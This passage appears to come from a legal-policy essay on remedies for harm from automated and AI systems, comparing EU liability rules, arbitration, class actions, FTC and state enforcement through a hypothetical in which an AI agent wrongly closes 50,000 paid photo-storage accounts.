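Two provisions would have helped the Cigna members who could not show that PxDx had handled their bills. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The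 company can rebut these presumptions, but it cannot avoid liability through its terms of service. However, a company may end up paying for harm that its product did not cause, because it too can have difficulty proving that a complicated system worked properly.

The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss of personal data such as family photographs. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. Mary Louis could not have used it to sue over her rejected rental application, and a patient whose only loss was a nursing home bill could not use it to recover the money.

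The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have added disclosure duties and a presumption about causation to lawsuits under each country's ordinary fault rules, which in some countries cover financial loss and discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Recent incidents with AI agents have revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

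### Fifty thousand canceled accounts

Suppose an American photo-storage company lets an AI agent close accounts whose owners have stopped paying. The agent misreads a payment file and closes 50,000 accounts that were paid up at $40 a year, a total loss of $2 million. The company refuses refunds, and its terms require individual arbitration.

| Route | Who can start it | Who decides | What the customers could get |
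|---|---|---|---|
| Individual arbitration | Each customer | An arbitrator | $40 each |
| Class action, if there were no arbitration clause | One customer for everyone | A judge | $2 million minus fees, or $30 each if lawyers take a quarter |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The agency | The agency, then a court | An order to stop, and refunds only by a slower route |
| State consumer protection law | The attorney general | A judge | Up to $40 each, with penalties going to the state |
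| The four state AI laws above | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing, because none covers photo storage |
| FRONTIER or MONITOR | The new regulator, if it has jurisdiction | The regulator | Nothing |
| SAFE AI draft | Depends on the final text | Probably a judge | Perhaps $2 million from the developer |
| EU directive, for European customers | Anyone whose photos are gone | A national court | The cost of the lost data, but not the $40 |

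Most people will not arbitrate over $40. If 50,000 people each lose $40 and file claims at the 0.2 percent rate that UnitedHealth's patients report for appeals, 100 people recover a total of $4,000 and the company keeps $1,996,000.

Anyone can complain to the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, but it does not resolve individual complaints. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of getting money back for consumers. To recover money now, it generally has to finish an administrative case first or show that the company broke a specific rule. It can still change a company's conduct. After the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, the FTC barred the company in 2023 from using the technology for surveillance for five years, but the customers received no money.

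A state attorney general could do the most here. In California, the maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation. If each closed account counted as a violation, the maximum would be $125 million. A judge would be unlikely to award anything close to that, but the company would have more reason to refund the $2 million. Getting an official to choose this case over hundreds of others would be difficult.

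If an automated agent refuses a patient a $40 Medicare service, she cannot appeal that refusal alone past the second level. A hearing before an administrative law judge requires about $200 in dispute, and federal court requires nearly $2,000, though patients can sometimes combine claims to reach these amounts. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services could fine an insurer for making 50,000 such refusals, but each patient would still have to appeal her own.

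### Public or private enforcement

Public enforcement has some advantages over private lawsuits. An attorney general takes no share of the refunds and can concentrate on the worst conduct, while private plaintiffs have a reason to pursue whatever violation pays. Walgreens, for example, faced potential liability of $160 million for digits printed on receipts, which may have harmed nobody. Officials can also write a rule for a whole industry after one investigation, whereas judges deciding separate cases may disagree, as they have about *Uhm* and *Barrows*.

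The main objection to relying on regulators is that they may stop acting when an administration's priorities change, as the EEOC did with disparate impact. Regulators are also poor substitutes for lawsuits when the government runs the software. In Michigan, the U.S. Department of Labor found in 2015 that the state's automatic fraud findings violated federal rules, but the $20 million settlement came from Grant Bauserman's lawsuit. Australia's Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 but did not stop it.

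Still, the Australian class action would have ended with its first, much smaller settlement if the Royal Commission had not published documents that supported a new claim. An investigator with the power to demand records can find evidence that private lawyers cannot. The lawyers can then use that evidence to seek compensation, which the investigator has no power to award.

California has tried combining public enforcement with private lawsuits in employment law. Under its Private Attorneys General Act, a worker can sue an employer on the state's behalf for violations that also affected colleagues, and an arbitration clause cannot fully block the suit. Employers complained that lawyers used the law to extract settlements over trivial payroll errors. In 2024 the legislature limited penalties for employers who had tried to comply and raised the workers' share of the penalties from 25 to 35 percent.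 A similar law for automated decisions would let one storage customer sue over all 50,000 accounts, with most of the penalties going to the state.
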